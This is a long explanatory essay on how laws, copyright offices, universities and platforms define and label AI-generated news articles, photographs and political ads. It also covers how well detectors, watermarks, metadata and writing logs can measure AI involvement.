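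Four days after the veto, the governor signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and said that AI regulation would be a key topic in her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). The veto therefore does not show that she opposes AI regulation in general. She could also sign the news bill in exchange for amendments. Clark reports that she approved at least five of the recent bills after legislators agreed to pass changes next year. A similar deal could define "substantially" or remove entertainment from the FAIR News Act.

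### AI-written articles in American newspapers

In October 2025, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues published *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check 186,000 articles published in the online editions of 1,500 newspapers in summer 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of the articles as AI-generated or as a mixture of human and AI writing.

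Russell and colleagues then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. In the first version of the study, which Press Gazette reported, the figure was five out of 100. If the larger sample is typical, nearly 9% of all the articles contained undisclosed AI text.

False alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Pangram estimates its false positive rate on news, the proportion of human-written articles it wrongly flags, at about 0.001%. A separate test by Jabarian and Imas, which found a rate of 0.08%, is more reassuring because two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the paper introducing Pangram. At 0.08%, Pangram would wrongly flag about 150 of 186,000 human-written articles, far fewer than the roughly 17,000 it flagged.

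AI use varied with the subject and the size of the newspaper. Press Gazette gives rates of 27.7% for weather, 16.1% for science and technology, 11.7% for health and 4.3% for war. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller local ones, according to The Decoder's *Nearly one in ten US newspaper articles are partly AI-written*. A labelling law would therefore affect small papers most, and they are the least able to afford a lawyer to interpret "substantially".

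The study does not show how many of the undisclosed articles would need a label under New York's bill. Many of the mixed articles would probably be exempt if a human had written part of them. Even an article that Pangram rated as fully AI-generated might contain a few creative changes by a human. An automated weather report is more likely to need the label than a health story that a reporter wrote with a chatbot, although an error in the health story could do more harm.

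### Newsroom guidelines and union contracts

Without a statute, American publishers mostly decide for themselves when to disclose AI use. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, Reuters, CBC and The Guardian had all released initial guidelines by summer 2023, and many other outlets have since followed. The guidelines overlap considerably, but editors revise them as new uses appear and settle unclear cases in their own newsrooms. Two papers can therefore treat the same AI-assisted story differently without either breaking a rule. The Society of Professional Journalists tells journalists in its code of ethics to "be accountable and transparent", but that principle does not specify how much AI use they should disclose to readers.

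Many newspapers have not published AI guidelines. Russell and colleagues found public AI policies at only 12 of the newspapers they checked. Press Gazette notes that some of the owners with the highest AI use publicly acknowledge certain uses, but such general statements don't help someone reading a particular article.

Union contracts are harder for a publisher to abandon because the union can enforce them. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative says contract negotiations have produced the strongest limits on AI in newsrooms over the past two years, and even the 80-member iHeart Podcast Union has secured some safeguards. Readers who suspect that a chatbot wrote a story cannot enforce these contracts. The FAIR News Act would not let them sue either, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

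## The same work under each rule

Suppose a reporter gives her notes on a town council election to a language model, which drafts a 1,000-word article. Her editor checks the facts, rewrites 200 words, leaves the other 800 as the model wrote them, and approves the result. The newspaper publishes the article on a website meant for readers in New York and the EU. The article appears beside a staff photographer's black-and-white photograph of an earlier election count, which has been colourised using AI.

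### The article

The newspaper must declare the AI text to the U.S. Copyright Office only if it applies to register the article. The application would have to include the declaration because 800 words of news prose would easily qualify for copyright if a person had written them.

The declaration should not prevent the newspaper from getting its registration. The U.S. Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, according to its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Jason Allen's lawsuit. The newspaper's registration would cover the editor's 200 words, if they are creative enough, and any of the reporter's own phrasing that survives from her notes. It would not cover the vote totals, because copyright does not protect facts.

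In the EU, the article needs no label because the editor has checked the facts and the newspaper takes responsibility for publication. This exemption matters because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count local politics as a matter of public interest. The model's provider must still put a hidden mark in the draft, because writing an article from notes goes beyond standard editing. These answers rely on the guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) approved in July but said would apply only after it had formally adopted them in every language. The duties in the AI Act itself already apply.

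New York's bill, which the governor has not signed, is harder to apply. AI "substantially composed" the article on almost any meaning of the phrase, so whether it needs a label depends on the exemption for content eligible for copyright. If eligibility is judged for the article as a whole, which is the more likely reading, the editor's 200 words probably exempt it.

That answer also depends on what the editor wrote. If her 200 words only corrected names and vote totals, they would add no creative expression, and the article might need a label after all. If she wrote a colourful new opening instead, the article could be exempt even if she had checked nothing.

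Suppose a student did the work of both the reporter and the editor, and submitted the article at a university with a 40% cap on AI text. The model wrote 80% of the words, so the article fails by word count. But the university would use a detector's score, which could be higher or lower.

### The colourised photograph

To decide whether to declare the photograph's colours, the newspaper has to ask whether they would be creative enough for copyright if a human had chosen them. The U.S. Copyright Office considered a similar question about films in *Copyright Registration for Colorized Versions of Black and White Motion Pictures* (1987). Artists coloured key frames by hand, and a computer coloured the frames in between. The Office agreed to register such films if people had made numerous choices from a wide range of colours, but called its decision "a close, narrow one". It continued to refuse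 registration for mere variations in colouring.

A typical film in that decision used as many as 4,000 colours, and a single photograph needs far fewer. But colouring every face, coat and banner in a crowd goes well beyond changing a background from green to blue, which the U.S. Copyright Office gave as an example of a de minimis change in its 2023 webinar, so it is uncertain whether the newspaper must declare the colours. It could avoid the question by registering the original photograph instead, as Robert Kasunic advised for pictures that people plan to alter with AI.

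In the EU, the provider of the colourising tool need not mark the picture, because the European Commission lists colourising as a minor alteration. The newspaper must still consider whether the result is a deepfake. A coat in the wrong colour would mislead few readers. But if the model gave a candidate's grey rosette the colour of a rival party, readers might think she belonged to that party. The picture might then need a label even though the editor had approved it, because the exemption for editorial review covers only text.

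### The advertisement

A campaign now uses the article's account of an opponent's voting record in a radio advertisement, read in the first person by an AI clone of her voice. Tennessee's bill and Oregon's law both require a disclaimer, even if the account is accurate. Tennessee's bill applies because it covers any ad made wholly or partly with generative AI. Oregon's law applies because it covers realistic depictions of a real person in events that did not occur, and listeners would believe she had spoken the words.

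If the campaign uses an AI voice that resembles nobody in particular, Tennessee still requires a disclaimer, but Oregon probably does not. If an actor reads the article in his own voice, Tennessee may still require one because AI wrote most of the script. Oregon's rule is harder to apply if a clone of the opponent's voice reads a speech she really gave. She said those words but never made that recording, so officials would have to decide whether the event "did not actually occur".

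The newspaper could face a similar problem without any campaign. If it offered the article as audio in a clone of the reporter's voice, it would have to label the recording in the EU, but not the written version with the same words.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows what happens when only one fact about the article changes. In one version, the editor skips the fact-check, although the newspaper's standards require it. In another, the website's software uses AI to rewrite the whole article in a livelier style after she approves it. In the last, she rewrites 800 words instead of 200. The university bases its answer on word count, and the advertisement uses the opponent's cloned voice.

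| Question | Original facts | No fact-check | AI rewrite after approval | Editor rewrites 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the newspaper declare AI text if it registers the article in the US? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough human writing remains to register | Probably yes |
| Must it label the article in the EU? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it have to label the article under New York's bill? | Uncertain; probably no | Uncertain; probably no | Uncertain | Probably no |
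| Would a student's version exceed a 40% cap? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the newspaper declare the photograph's colours if it registers the colour version in the US? | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Must it label the photograph in the EU? | Uncertain; depends on the colours | Uncertain; depends on the colours | Uncertain; depends on the colours | Uncertain; depends on the colours |
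| Does the advertisement need a disclaimer in Tennessee? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need one in Oregon? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skipping the fact-check changes the result for the article only under the EU rule. The published version may contain an invented vote total, but the same people and the same model wrote its sentences.

The late AI rewrite requires an EU label. If none of the editor's or reporter's wording survives the rewrite, the Copyright Office would refuse to register the article, and New York's exemption, which depends on copyright, would not apply. If enough of their wording survives, the newspaper can still register that part and claim the exemption.

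When the editor rewrites 800 words, the AI share falls to 20%. A student who did this would stay under a 40% cap but exceed the 15% limit that some Chinese universities set. The student would also break Xi'an Jiaotong University's rule against pasting AI text into a thesis. In New York, the newspaper could still claim the exemption, and it could now also argue that AI had not "substantially" composed the article. It should still declare the remaining 200 words to the Copyright Office, unless they are only scattered words and short phrases. In the EU, the article still needs no label because the editor had already checked the original version. If the editor had rewritten 800 words without checking the facts, the article would need one.

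### Why medical device law gives no answer

US medical device law does not apply to any version of the article, because nobody intended the software to help diagnose or treat a patient. The FDA's test depends on what a tool is for and whether a clinician can check its advice, not on who wrote the text.

A function test works only for the uses its drafters had in mind. To apply the FDA's approach to news, legislators would have to decide what readers rely on an article for and what harm a mistake could do. They might require a label unless readers could check the article against its sources. The newspaper could then avoid the label by linking to the official results, even if no editor had read the draft. Links might let readers check vote totals, but not a quotation from a private interview. A doctor who reviews a recommendation has medical training and can examine the patient, while a newspaper's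 readers often depend on the reporter.

### Why one definition would not serve every rule

Better drafting would remove some of the uncertainty in the table. A definition of "substantially", for example, would make New York's bill easier to apply. But most of the differences would remain because the rules protect different things.

Copyright is meant to encourage people to create. Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that a growing volume of AI output would weaken that incentive, while others argued that protecting the output would lead to more new works. Neither argument depends on whether an article is accurate, so a fact-check does not affect its copyright. The declaration has the narrower purpose of giving courts and the public a reliable record of what the author contributed.

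A university needs to know what a particular student can do. If a friend rewrote 200 words of her article, the AI percentage would be the same, but the student would be submitting someone else's work. The Copyright Office would count the friend's words as human authorship, as long as the application identified the authors correctly.

The European Commission says the AI Act's transparency duties should reduce deception, manipulation and fraud, and protect trust in information. An editor's fact-check serves those aims even if a model wrote every sentence. The New York State Senate bill instead declares a strong government interest in "the preservation of human news work", so its exemption depends on human writing. Election disclaimers help voters judge whether a candidate really said what they hear, and medical device regulation protects patients from unsafe advice.

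Suppose legislators applied one definition to all these fields and called a work AI-generated if AI made more than half of it. The election article would qualify. But a campaign could, without a disclaimer, add one fabricated sentence to a genuine recording of an opponent, and a novelist would not have to declare a chapter that a chatbot wrote. A diagnostic program could go unregulated because its one-word answer was a small part of a doctor's report.

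A definition that covered any use of AI would include all three, but also a textbook whose publisher used AI to number the pages. No percentage between these extremes would solve the problem, because even a short fabricated sentence can mislead voters.

New York's bill also shows the risk of borrowing a threshold from another field. A low standard meant to protect modest creative works could exempt an article that AI mostly wrote. The European Commission treats labelling and copyright separately, stating that labelling a deepfake does not affect its eligibility for copyright.

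### The case for a shared vocabulary

The best argument for a common definition is that the newspaper has to apply several tests to one article, and readers must work out what "AI-generated" means each time they see it. Regulators, publishers and universities could reduce both problems by agreeing on terms to describe how people use AI, while keeping their own thresholds.

For the election article, the newspaper could use one short record for each rule. It would state that the reporter supplied the notes, the model drafted 1,000 words, the editor rewrote 200 of them and checked the facts, and AI changed nothing after she approved the article. The newspaper would still need the text to judge whether the editor's words were creative. A label saying only "AI-assisted" would not be enough to answer any of the questions about the article.

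The Copyright Office already uses the same terms and procedure for novels, films and computer programs. It treats AI output as a fifth category of "unclaimable material", alongside material that is already published, already registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. The European Commission similarly wants people to interpret "editorial responsibility" in the AI Act in line with EU media law, although the term also applies to organisations outside the press.

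In both cases, the shared terms serve closely related purposes. Terms that suited a newspaper, a university and a hospital would be harder to find. "Human review" includes a fact-check in the Commission's guidelines, but it may not under California's law on clinic messages. If both used the phrase without explaining it, a clinic that met California's requirement might wrongly assume that its AI-written health articles needed no label in the EU.

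A useful vocabulary would have separate terms for reading a text, checking its facts and having the authority to reject it. The newspaper could then record that its editor read the text, checked its facts and could have rejected it, while a clinic could record that a nurse only read the message.

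## Can the degree of AI involvement be measured?

Anyone measuring how much AI contributed to a text first has to decide what to count, such as the words it wrote, the ideas it supplied, its influence on the structure or the time it saved. These measures can give opposite results for the same passage.

The woman writing about the library closure might type this note into her chatbot: "council says hardly anyone uses it but they only count weekday loans, I saw 41 kids there on Sat". The chatbot turns it into prose:

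> The council describes the library as little used, but its figures cover only weekday loans, and 41 children were there on a single Saturday.

The reverse can also happen. She asks for an argument against the closure, and the chatbot suggests that the branch's users would move to the central library, which would then need more staff. She writes the sentences herself:

> If the branch closes, its readers will queue at the central library, and the council will have to pay someone to serve them.

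| What one counts | AI's share of the first passage | AI's share of the second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Nearly all | None |
| Ideas | None | Nearly all |
| Structure | Little, because the chatbot kept the order of her note | Most, because she followed the steps of its argument |
| Time saved | A few minutes of writing | Perhaps an hour of thinking, or none if she would soon have had the same idea |

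Time saved is the least useful measure because it depends on what she would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

The difference between words and ideas mattered in a dispute over a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece in August 2026. As Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount in *IdeaLens*, the detector Pangram rated the piece, by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, as 100% AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended him, saying the piece gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Pangram's score couldn't settle whether it did, because the score concerned only the wording. Rajendhran and colleagues had built a detector for ideas, also called IdeaLens, which gave a 98% probability that the ideas came from AI too. That was only a statistical prediction, and Druckenmiller's chat logs would have been better evidence,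 but Gigot offered none.

### How detectors work

Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable the words are, since language models favour likely continuations. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across the text. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model assigns the changed versions a lower probability. Gehring and Paaßen (2025) explain in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* that changes to AI text usually lower its probability because a model tends to produce wording close to a peak in its own probabilities.

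Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, models trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that are hard for the model to classify and add them to the training data to reduce false alarms.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cutoff reduces false accusations but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set the cutoff to keep the rate within that limit.

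### Text written entirely by a person or by AI

The best detectors are now very accurate when a text is written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial conflicts, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in each of six genres. GPTZero and Originality.ai stayed below 3%, while RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged between 31% and 78%. Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's cutoff to these same passages, which probably overstates every detector's accuracy.

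Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI wrote from a short prompt. But when Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results. They missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing.

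General-purpose models can now match the specialised detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models more than 36,000 documents with a simple prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram.

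In a test closer to everyday use, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted before they could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero, which gave the researchers free access, labelled at most 0.3% of them as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram labelled about 0.1% or fewer as AI-written.

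The error rate rose when Isley and colleagues also counted essays that the detectors labelled "mixed". Pangram then flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of the essays, depending on the year. Each applicant submitted several essays, so 6% to 12% of applicants had at least one essay falsely flagged. A university that wants to catch partial AI use may therefore have to accept many more false accusations than one that looks only for fully AI-written essays.

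### Non-native writers and disguised AI text

Earlier research suggested that detectors are biased against non-native writers, but Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than many students, so the result may not hold for weaker writers. Pangram, which sells its detector, reports that version 3.3 wrongly flags non-native English less often than the previous version. In announcing that version, Pangram also acknowledged slightly more false positives on human writing that has passed through Google Translate.

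Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts in a non-English collection, while an open-source detector caught 36%.

Paraphrasing hides AI authorship less well than it used to. Rajendhran and colleagues found that attempts to hide AI authorship reduced Pangram 4's detection rate by about five percentage points on average. Pangram still detected 95% of AI-generated student essays after a paraphrasing program had rewritten them.

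### Mixed text

A threshold such as "substantially" matters most for text that combines human and AI work, where AI involvement is much harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that AI editing has no consistent stylistic footprint, as *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports. AI editing does leave some traces. For example, the word "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, but people also use the word, so its presence doesn't prove that AI edited a text.

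Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees, then ran 12 detectors on the roughly 14,700 results. One detector, GLTR, flagged 7% of the original texts but 41% of those that GPT-4o had polished very slightly. Another, RoBERTa-large, flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so its flags were almost no help in telling how much AI had changed. Detection rates also depended on which model had polished the text, averaging 46% for Llama 2 but only 23% for DeepSeek-V3.

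Whether a detector is wrong to flag a lightly polished text depends on the rule. A university that bans all AI use would want the text flagged, while one that permits grammar correction would not. A detector that can't distinguish light polishing from heavy rewriting is no use to a university that permits only light polishing.

Gehring and Paaßen tested how the choice of rule affects detection. They arranged student essays in eight levels, from unaided work, through drafts that AI had corrected or rewritten, to essays that AI had written from the assignment alone and then disguised. They moved the boundary of acceptable use along this scale and allowed each detector a 5% false positive rate. One detector caught 91% of the unacceptable essays when the rule allowed no AI, and 39% when the rule allowed AI to correct and rewrite a student's own draft. All four detectors tested were research tools,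 and none had been trained on the intermediate levels.

Newer detectors still often flag writing that AI has only lightly edited. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on essays from the same collection and reduced its labels to two, human and AI. Pangram flagged 55% of the student essays as AI after a model had made minor corrections, and 94% after a model had rewritten them while keeping the content.

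#### Measuring the extent of editing

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) explains why counting the words AI wrote may be impossible even in principle. If a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, each word has one author. But if the chatbot paraphrases the person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the chatbot's wording, and it makes no sense to attribute individual words to either.

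The EditLens detector estimates how much AI changed a text. Its developers had AI models edit human texts using 303 instructions, measured how far each result differed from the original, and trained a model to predict that difference from the edited text alone. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero. Three of its four developers have ties to Pangram Labs, which has since built the technology into its detector.

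The score depends on what counts as a difference. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used counts how many phrases in the edited text resemble phrases in the original, so it ignores deletions. If an AI tool cut the sentence saying that hospital waiting times had fallen for children, this measure would record no change, although readers would get a different account.

A single score also hides what kind of editing took place. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, divide it into scope (Q), the proportion of words that AI affected, and intensity (M), the average size of the changes to those words. The total amount of editing (S) is the product of the two:

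S = Q × M

The total is 0.2 whether AI slightly altered 80% of the words, with an intensity of 0.25, or heavily rewrote 25% of them, with an intensity of 0.8. A teacher might accept the first as polishing but object to the second if the rewritten quarter contained the main argument.

Bao and colleagues' detector locates edited words fairly well, but its estimates of how much AI changed each replaced word correlate only modestly with the actual changes (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Its overall scores agree closely with those of EditLens, but this is weak confirmation because Bao and colleagues trained it on the EditLens data.

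#### Measuring ideas

IdeaLens reduces a text to an outline of its claims, events and organisation, then estimates whether the outline came from a person or AI. Rajendhran and colleagues had AI write documents from increasingly detailed plans based on human texts. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents written from only a topic, but 7% of those written from a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines, because AI had written all the sentences.

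In the reverse case, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories in their own words from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of the stories and Pangram flagged 8%. Both tools worked roughly as their developers intended, but they disagreed on most of the stories. IdeaLens assigns one of only two labels, so it can't properly describe a text whose ideas came partly from a person and partly from AI. Pangram gave the researchers credits to use its detector.

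Leading general-purpose models also give conflicting answers about where ideas came from. In Desai and colleagues' tests on human-written stories with AI ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A student could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same story from two leading models.

#### What a percentage means

Researchers do not agree on when a text becomes "AI-edited". Desai and colleagues applied the term to any human text that had passed through a language model, including a set in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram uses its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions conflicted, Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts.

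A detector's percentage can be equally ambiguous. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) divides each book into short sections and calculates the percentage that Pangram does not label as human-written. Pangram (2026) has separate labels for light and moderate AI assistance, but this calculation treats them the same as full generation. A novel that AI lightly edited throughout could score 100%, while one in which AI wrote 30% of the sections from scratch would score 30%.

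The choice of label can also change the result for a whole group. Isley and colleagues found that between 46% and 76% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay involving AI, depending on the detector and the labels counted. For a percentage cap to be meaningful, a university would need to specify the detector, its version and the method of calculation.

### How many flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most people follow the rules. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays correctly flags 800. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 human-written essays, so 90 of its 890 flags are wrong. With a rate of 5%, 450 of its 1,250 flags are wrong.

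| AI-written essays out of 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Proportion of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

In the last row, more than half of the flags are wrong even though the detector is no worse than in the second row. If p is the proportion of essays that AI wrote, t the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, the proportion of flags that are wrong is:

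(1 − p)f ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]

The best detectors now come close to the first row on unaided human writing, but permitted editing can raise the number of wrong flags again. If 3,000 of the 9,000 honest students used AI only to correct their grammar, as their university allows, and the detector flags 10% of their essays, that produces 300 wrong flags. A 1% rate for the other 6,000 students produces 60 more, so 360 of the 1,160 flags, or 31%, are wrong. The seller could still truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate on unaided writing.

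### Watermarks

A watermark adds a hidden signal to a model's output, so detecting it doesn't depend on recognising a style. In one simple scheme for text, the developer uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

In 200 words of human text, about 100 would come from the favoured half by chance. The model's output might contain 140, a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. If an editor then replaces half of the words, the count falls to about 120, which chance would produce in about three texts out of 1,000. In a 20-word text, 14 favoured words would prove little, because chance produces at least that many about 6% of the time.

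Editing, paraphrasing and translation can weaken or remove a text watermark. Gehring and Paaßen left watermarks out of their 2025 tests for this reason and because widely used language models did not have them. The EU now requires providers to mark AI output, but a person can still use an older model or run one that adds no mark. An image watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, and heavy editing or regeneration by another AI system may destroy it.

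The number of favoured words roughly indicates how much of the model's wording survives, but not how much the model contributed overall. A chatbot that only translated the library article could leave as strong a watermark as one that wrote it from scratch. If the woman took her whole argument from the chatbot but wrote every sentence herself, the article would have no watermark.

### Provenance metadata and Meta's "Made with AI" label

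Provenance metadata can record more about how someone used a tool. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies support, attaches a digitally signed record to a file. The record can name the camera or program, list actions such as cropping, and indicate whether AI generated all or part of a picture. The signature makes later changes to the record detectable.

The record is easy to lose, however. A screenshot doesn't copy it, many websites strip metadata from uploaded files, and a user can delete it. So a file without metadata may still be AI-made.

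Accurate metadata can also lead to a misleading label. In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to pictures on its social networks when it found industry-standard signals of AI use in the files. Photographers complained that Meta was labelling real photographs, including some they had only retouched with AI tools. For the retouched photographs, the metadata correctly recorded the use of AI, but the label suggested that AI had made the pictures.

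In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. That September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited, and kept it in plain view on those that AI had generated. This suited the photographers better, but it rested on the assumption that editing matters less than generation. An edit can also change what a picture shows, for example by adding a crowd to a photograph of an empty street.

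### Writing-process logs

A writing-process log records how a text developed. A word processor's version history keeps earlier drafts and the times of changes. Programs such as Grammarly Authorship can also distinguish text the writer typed from text she pasted or generated with AI. A log can show that the writer pasted 800 words at once, or that she spent three evenings revising them. In the Hingham school case, the revision history was easier to interpret than the detector's flag.

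A record of prompts and outputs makes more exact measures possible. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate how much of the information in an AI-assisted text came from the person. The estimated share was highest when AI polished a person's draft, lower when it wrote from their summary, and lowest when they supplied only a title or a subject. In its main form, the calculation requires the person's input, the output and the model's probabilities, but a teacher who receives only the finished essay has only the output.

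Logs can also mislead. A student can read a chatbot's answer on her phone and type it into the document by hand, with pauses and corrections. Another student might plan her essay on a walk and then type it quickly, which could look suspicious. A log is most reliable when it covers the writer's chatbot conversations as well as the document, but it also reveals the most about the writer.

A full log is a serious intrusion on privacy. It contains abandoned sentences, private questions and working hours, and a record of typing speed might reveal an injury or illness. A reporter's log could include the name of a confidential source, even if she removed it before publication. Deleting the writer's name may not make the log anonymous. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it correctly named the reviewer from the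 text alone in 55% of cases.

Writers could keep their logs private and disclose them only in a dispute, which would usually protect most of them. But a writer without a log, perhaps because she never used AI, would have less evidence to defend herself with.

### Ranking the five kinds of test

The table ranks the five kinds of test by how easily an outsider can observe the facts they depend on, starting with the easiest.

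| Rank | Test | What an outsider can learn without records | What good records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effect | What the work appears to show | Whether the scene or recording is authentic |
| 2 | Function | What a product can do, but little about how someone used it | Which tasks the user gave the AI |
| 3 | Share | Whether AI probably wrote all or none of the wording | How much each party wrote, once the rule specifies what to count |
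| 4 | Control | Occasionally, which of a person's own drawings or sentences survive in the output | Which human choices led to which features |
| 5 | Review | Almost nothing | Who approved the work and when, but not how carefully |

Effect tests are the easiest to apply because a regulator can watch the same video as the audience. A function test is nearly as easy to apply to a product, since an inspector can run medical software and see whether it analyses scans. It is much harder to apply to a student who says she used a chatbot only for grammar.

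Share tests would have ranked lower a few years ago, before detectors could identify most fully AI-written prose with few false alarms. Detectors are now accurate enough to support a rule against submitting a chatbot's essay unchanged, but they are much less useful for deciding whether AI wrote 35% or 45% of a thesis.

Control and review tests both depend heavily on records. With good records, a review test may be easier to apply, because an editor's approval is a single event, while deciding who controlled the expression requires a judgement about every creative choice. Without records, review is the hardest fact to observe, because an article that an editor checked and found nothing wrong with is identical to one she never opened.

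## Can the rules be enforced?

An authority that cannot observe whether a threshold was crossed can still enforce it if the person who knows the facts has to prove them. For example, an editor knows whether she read an article, and a novelist knows which chapter a chatbot wrote. Some rules require these people to produce evidence, some accept their word, and others leave an official to establish the facts.

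### Who has to prove what

Copyright registration starts from the applicant's declaration, so the U.S. Copyright Office can register a work like *Zarya of the Dawn* without knowing that AI was used. But if the Office doubts that a human contributed enough, the applicant has to supply the evidence, as Invoke did with its time-lapse video. In an infringement suit, the defendant has to prove that the applicant made a knowing error serious enough to undo the registration.

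A university normally has to support a finding of misconduct. Chinese universities with percentage caps partly shift this burden to the student, who must revise a thesis that scores too high or dispute the score before the university has proved anything. Under New York's news bill, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that AI had substantially created an article. A publisher relying on the copyright exemption would in practice need to show what its journalists wrote.

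The law firm Paul, Weiss says the EU's exemption for editor-reviewed articles requires documented workflows, not just an assertion that the review took place. The Code of Practice doesn't require a record for each article, so an authority may still have to question the editor or look for traces of the review in the publishing system.

| Rule | Who has to show what | What the authority can withhold or demand | Possible sanction |
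|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright registration | The applicant declares AI material; a defendant who attacks the registration must prove a knowing error | Registration | Loss of the registration |
| University thesis rules | The university supports its finding, though a high detector score can leave the student to explain | The degree, and often drafts or logs | Loss of the degree |
| New York's news bill (unsigned) | The attorney general proves that an article needed a label | Records, by subpoena | $1,000, then $5,000 per offence; an injunction |
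| US medical device law | The manufacturer submits evidence of safety and performance, where the device needs review | Permission to sell | No lawful sale |
| EU labelling of news text | The publisher shows that someone competent reviewed the article | Evidence of the review | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Withholding approval and demanding records

Enforcement is easiest when whoever has the duty wants something from the authority. A company that makes software to find nodules on lung scans can't sell it until the FDA has completed any review the device needs. If the evidence is incomplete, the company has to wait, and the FDA doesn't have to track anything down. Universities have similar power before they award a degree, as does the NIH before it awards a grant. The U.S. Copyright Office could use its power more than it does, but it receives so many applications that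 it asks only for a short description of the AI material.

This power works only on people who apply. A manufacturer that believes its diagnostic software is exempt from device law may never file anything, so the FDA might first hear of the product from a complaint. Newspapers and campaigns don't apply for permission to publish, and an American court would almost certainly strike down a law requiring them to.

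An authority that has no approval to withhold needs the power to demand documents. In the EU, this is the job of national market surveillance authorities. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they will judge companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice case by case, and may ask for a detailed comparison of their measures with the Code's. Signing the Code doesn't protect a company that fails to follow it, because the authorities can still investigate its practices. Enforcement may be stricter in some countries than in others.

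New York's bill would require a newsroom to label articles but would not require it to keep its prompts and drafts, so a newspaper that routinely deleted its chatbot conversations might have little to hand over in response to a demand for documents.

The duty on AI providers to mark their output is easier to check. According to Paul, Weiss, the Code requires providers to offer a tool that detects their systems' output, and to give regulators, journalists and researchers free access to it. An inspector can generate a picture and check whether the tool finds the mark, without reading anyone's files or deciding how much a human contributed.

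### What a violation costs

EU fines for breaking the labelling and marking duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so a media group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two figures, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

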